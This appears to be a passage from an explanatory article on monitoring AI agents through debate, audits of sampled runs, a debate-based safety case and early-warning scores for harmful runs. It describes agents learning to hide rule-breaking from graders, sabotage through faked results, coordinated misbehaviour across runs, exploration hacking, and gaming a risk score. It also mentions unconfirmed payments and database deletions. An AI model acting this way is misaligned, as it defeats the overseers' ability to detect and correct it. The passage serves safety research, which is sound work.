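This no longer holds once a verdict that uses the reasoning becomes a reward. Suppose the shop's agent writes that switching to UTC will hide the bug, the critic quotes this, and the agent loses. The agent can avoid the next penalty by not hiding bugs, or by hiding them without writing about it. Training rewards both changes, and the second may be easier to learn.

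Developers can do this without meaning to. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which OpenAI accidentally gave automated graders the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI argued that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* had also found that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, caused no meaningful decline in monitorability. The later GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but this doesn't show that graders were the cause.

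It is safer to hide the agent's reasoning from both the judge and the critic in a training debate, as Google DeepMind's researchers did by showing them only the visible solution. The critic loses some of its best evidence, but the reasoning remains available for audits whose verdicts are never used as rewards. Some training pressure on the reasoning would remain if developers kept retraining the agent until the audits looked clean.

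### Auditing a sample of runs

In an audit, the developer holds debates about some finished runs to learn how often the agent breaks its rules. If an agent completes 1,000 runs a day and 20 are faulty, a random daily sample of 50 contains one faulty run on average, and none on about one day in three.

False accusations distort the audit's result. Suppose the critic flags 90% of faulty runs and 28% of clean ones, like the best lone reader of long computer tasks, and the judge upholds all true accusations and 5% of false ones. The critic would accuse about 14 clean runs a day. The audit would find a fault rate of 3.2% instead of the true 2%, and more than four in ten of its guilty verdicts would be wrong. There would be only one or two guilty verdicts a day, so a person could check each one in full.

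A random sample will probably miss a rare fault, such as the only database deletion that day. A developer could also debate every run that contains a deletion, a payment or a change of permissions, and keep those runs out of the estimate.

### A safety case that tolerates some mistakes

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. It focuses mainly on the danger of sabotage, for example through faked results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

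The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim is supported by debating every action the agent takes and updating the agent through training at regular intervals. The fourth depends on how many bad actions sabotage requires, a number Buhl and colleagues call Z.

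An agent that takes 2,000 actions per run with an ε of 0.1% makes two bad ones on average. If the errors are independent, only about one run in 20,000 contains enough bad actions for sabotage that takes ten, but 86% of runs contain enough for sabotage that takes one. The limit restricts how often the agent errs but not how much damage each error does, so it suits work where single mistakes are tolerable.

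The runs may not be independent, especially if the agent wants to cause harm. It could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and commit ten bad actions in the fifth, and the average would still be two. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to isolate the runs, but acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate anyway. They also have a version of the model trained as a checker debate the final paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. This check helps less if the debates all miss the same flaw.

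The claims about training are also unproven. The agent might avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues know of no robust way to rule out this problem, called exploration hacking. They chose prover-estimator debate as their example because it is meant to defeat obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou later trained language models with that protocol on reasoning tasks with long inputs, and they report misaligned incentives even though they matched the rewards to the theory. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

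The third claim, like the fourth, fails for irreversible actions. Training during use corrects an agent only after it has made a mistake, which is too late if it has deleted a database. One suggestion is to debate actions the agent is considering instead of ones it has taken.

### Deciding before an action takes effect

A person who spent nine minutes on each of the shop agent's 2,048 tool calls would need 307 hours for one run, so the harness has to choose when to call for a debate. It can always pause for some actions, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. But danger can also build up over several ordinary-looking steps, and researchers have developed early-warning scores for this.

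#### Limiting false alarms

Many systems ask a model after each step how likely the run is to succeed, and raise an alarm if the estimate drops too low. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with each check. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of good runs would trigger one within 20 steps.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns such scores into an alarm with a known error rate. From a set of finished runs with known outcomes, it uses some to learn to estimate, at each step, how many times more typical the scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones. It then finds the highest value this ratio reached in each of the remaining successful runs, and uses these values to set the alarm threshold so that, with high probability, no more than a chosen share of successful runs will cross it.

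With false alarms limited to 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the method caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones. The original, uncorrected scores caught 84% of failing runs but wrongly flagged 60% of successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, with a false-alarm limit of 30%, the method stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

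These limits are far too loose for an alarm that interrupts people. A limit of 1% is possible, but with the study's settings it would take at least 765 successful runs to set the threshold. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, so a developer who retrains the agent should set the threshold again.

For irreversible actions, missed faults are worse than false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that one can reverse the method to limit misses instead. But that takes hundreds of failed runs, and few developers have that many examples of a failure such as a deleted database. The experiments test whether the method can predict wrong answers to questions, and the paper leaves the detection of harmful runs to future work.

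#### Warnings about harm

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the two systems called TRACE, tries to predict whether a run will end up unsafe. A separate model reads the run as it unfolds, and a small network estimates the probability of harm from that model's internal states. The researchers trained the network with one label per run, so nobody had to mark the dangerous steps. In one example, an agent collects data on potential customers, stores personal information, uses access tokens and finally starts a payment that nobody confirmed. The warning score rises sharply at the sixth step, before the payment.

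On ATBench, a collection of recorded agent runs, the two versions of the system flagged 41% and 48% of the unsafe runs before the last step. About three quarters of the early warnings from the 41% version were correct. These figures are consistent with 41 correct warnings and 13 false ones in a test set of about 200 runs, half of them unsafe. Among 1,000 real runs, 20 of them unsafe, the same rates would give about 8 correct warnings and 126 false ones.

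The measure counts any alert before the last step as early, so an early warning may still come after the harm has happened. A monitor can also score well by warning too often. One variant, trained to treat every moment of an unsafe run as dangerous, flagged 87% of unsafe runs early, but only 57% of its early warnings were correct. The runs average about nine turns, so the results may not apply to runs with thousands of events.

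Li and colleagues also used the scores to reward single actions. They had a small model propose several next steps at various points in recorded runs and trained it to prefer those with lower risk scores. GPT-5.2 then rated 18% of its choices as unsafe, down from 22%. Since nobody could carry out the actions, the test doesn't show whether the agent would still have finished its tasks. An agent trained this way might also learn to keep the score low without becoming safer, so a developer shouldn't use the same score to train the agent and to raise alarms about it.

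#### Could a debate follow in time?

Neither study paused a working agent for a debate, and there seem to be no published measurements of how long a debate would take. Most of the delay would come from reading the trace. If the debaters read along during the run, they would already know the earlier events when the harness stopped the agent, and they could write 150 words each within seconds or minutes. A model judge would add little time. A human judge would need about nine minutes, plus however long it takes to reach them.

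Two such pauses would hardly matter in a run of several hours. A person would need 20 hours to judge the 134 warnings per 1,000 runs in the ATBench example, and would spend most of that time on false alarms. A model could decide the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

Debaters have less evidence before an action than after it, because they can't yet cite the result. This makes little difference if they disagree about permission. When an agent is about to delete a folder, for example, the critic can already cite the message in which the user withdrew the request. The missing result matters much more if they disagree about consequences, such as whether a script will delete only temporary files. They would then have to cite the script itself, or somebody would have to run it on a copy of the machine first.

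If the judge can't decide, the agent should normally wait, since a delayed deletion does less harm than a wrong one. But an agent repairing a payment system during an outage may do more harm by waiting than by acting. Whoever delegates the task should therefore decide beforehand which actions the agent may take without a verdict and how long it has to wait for one.
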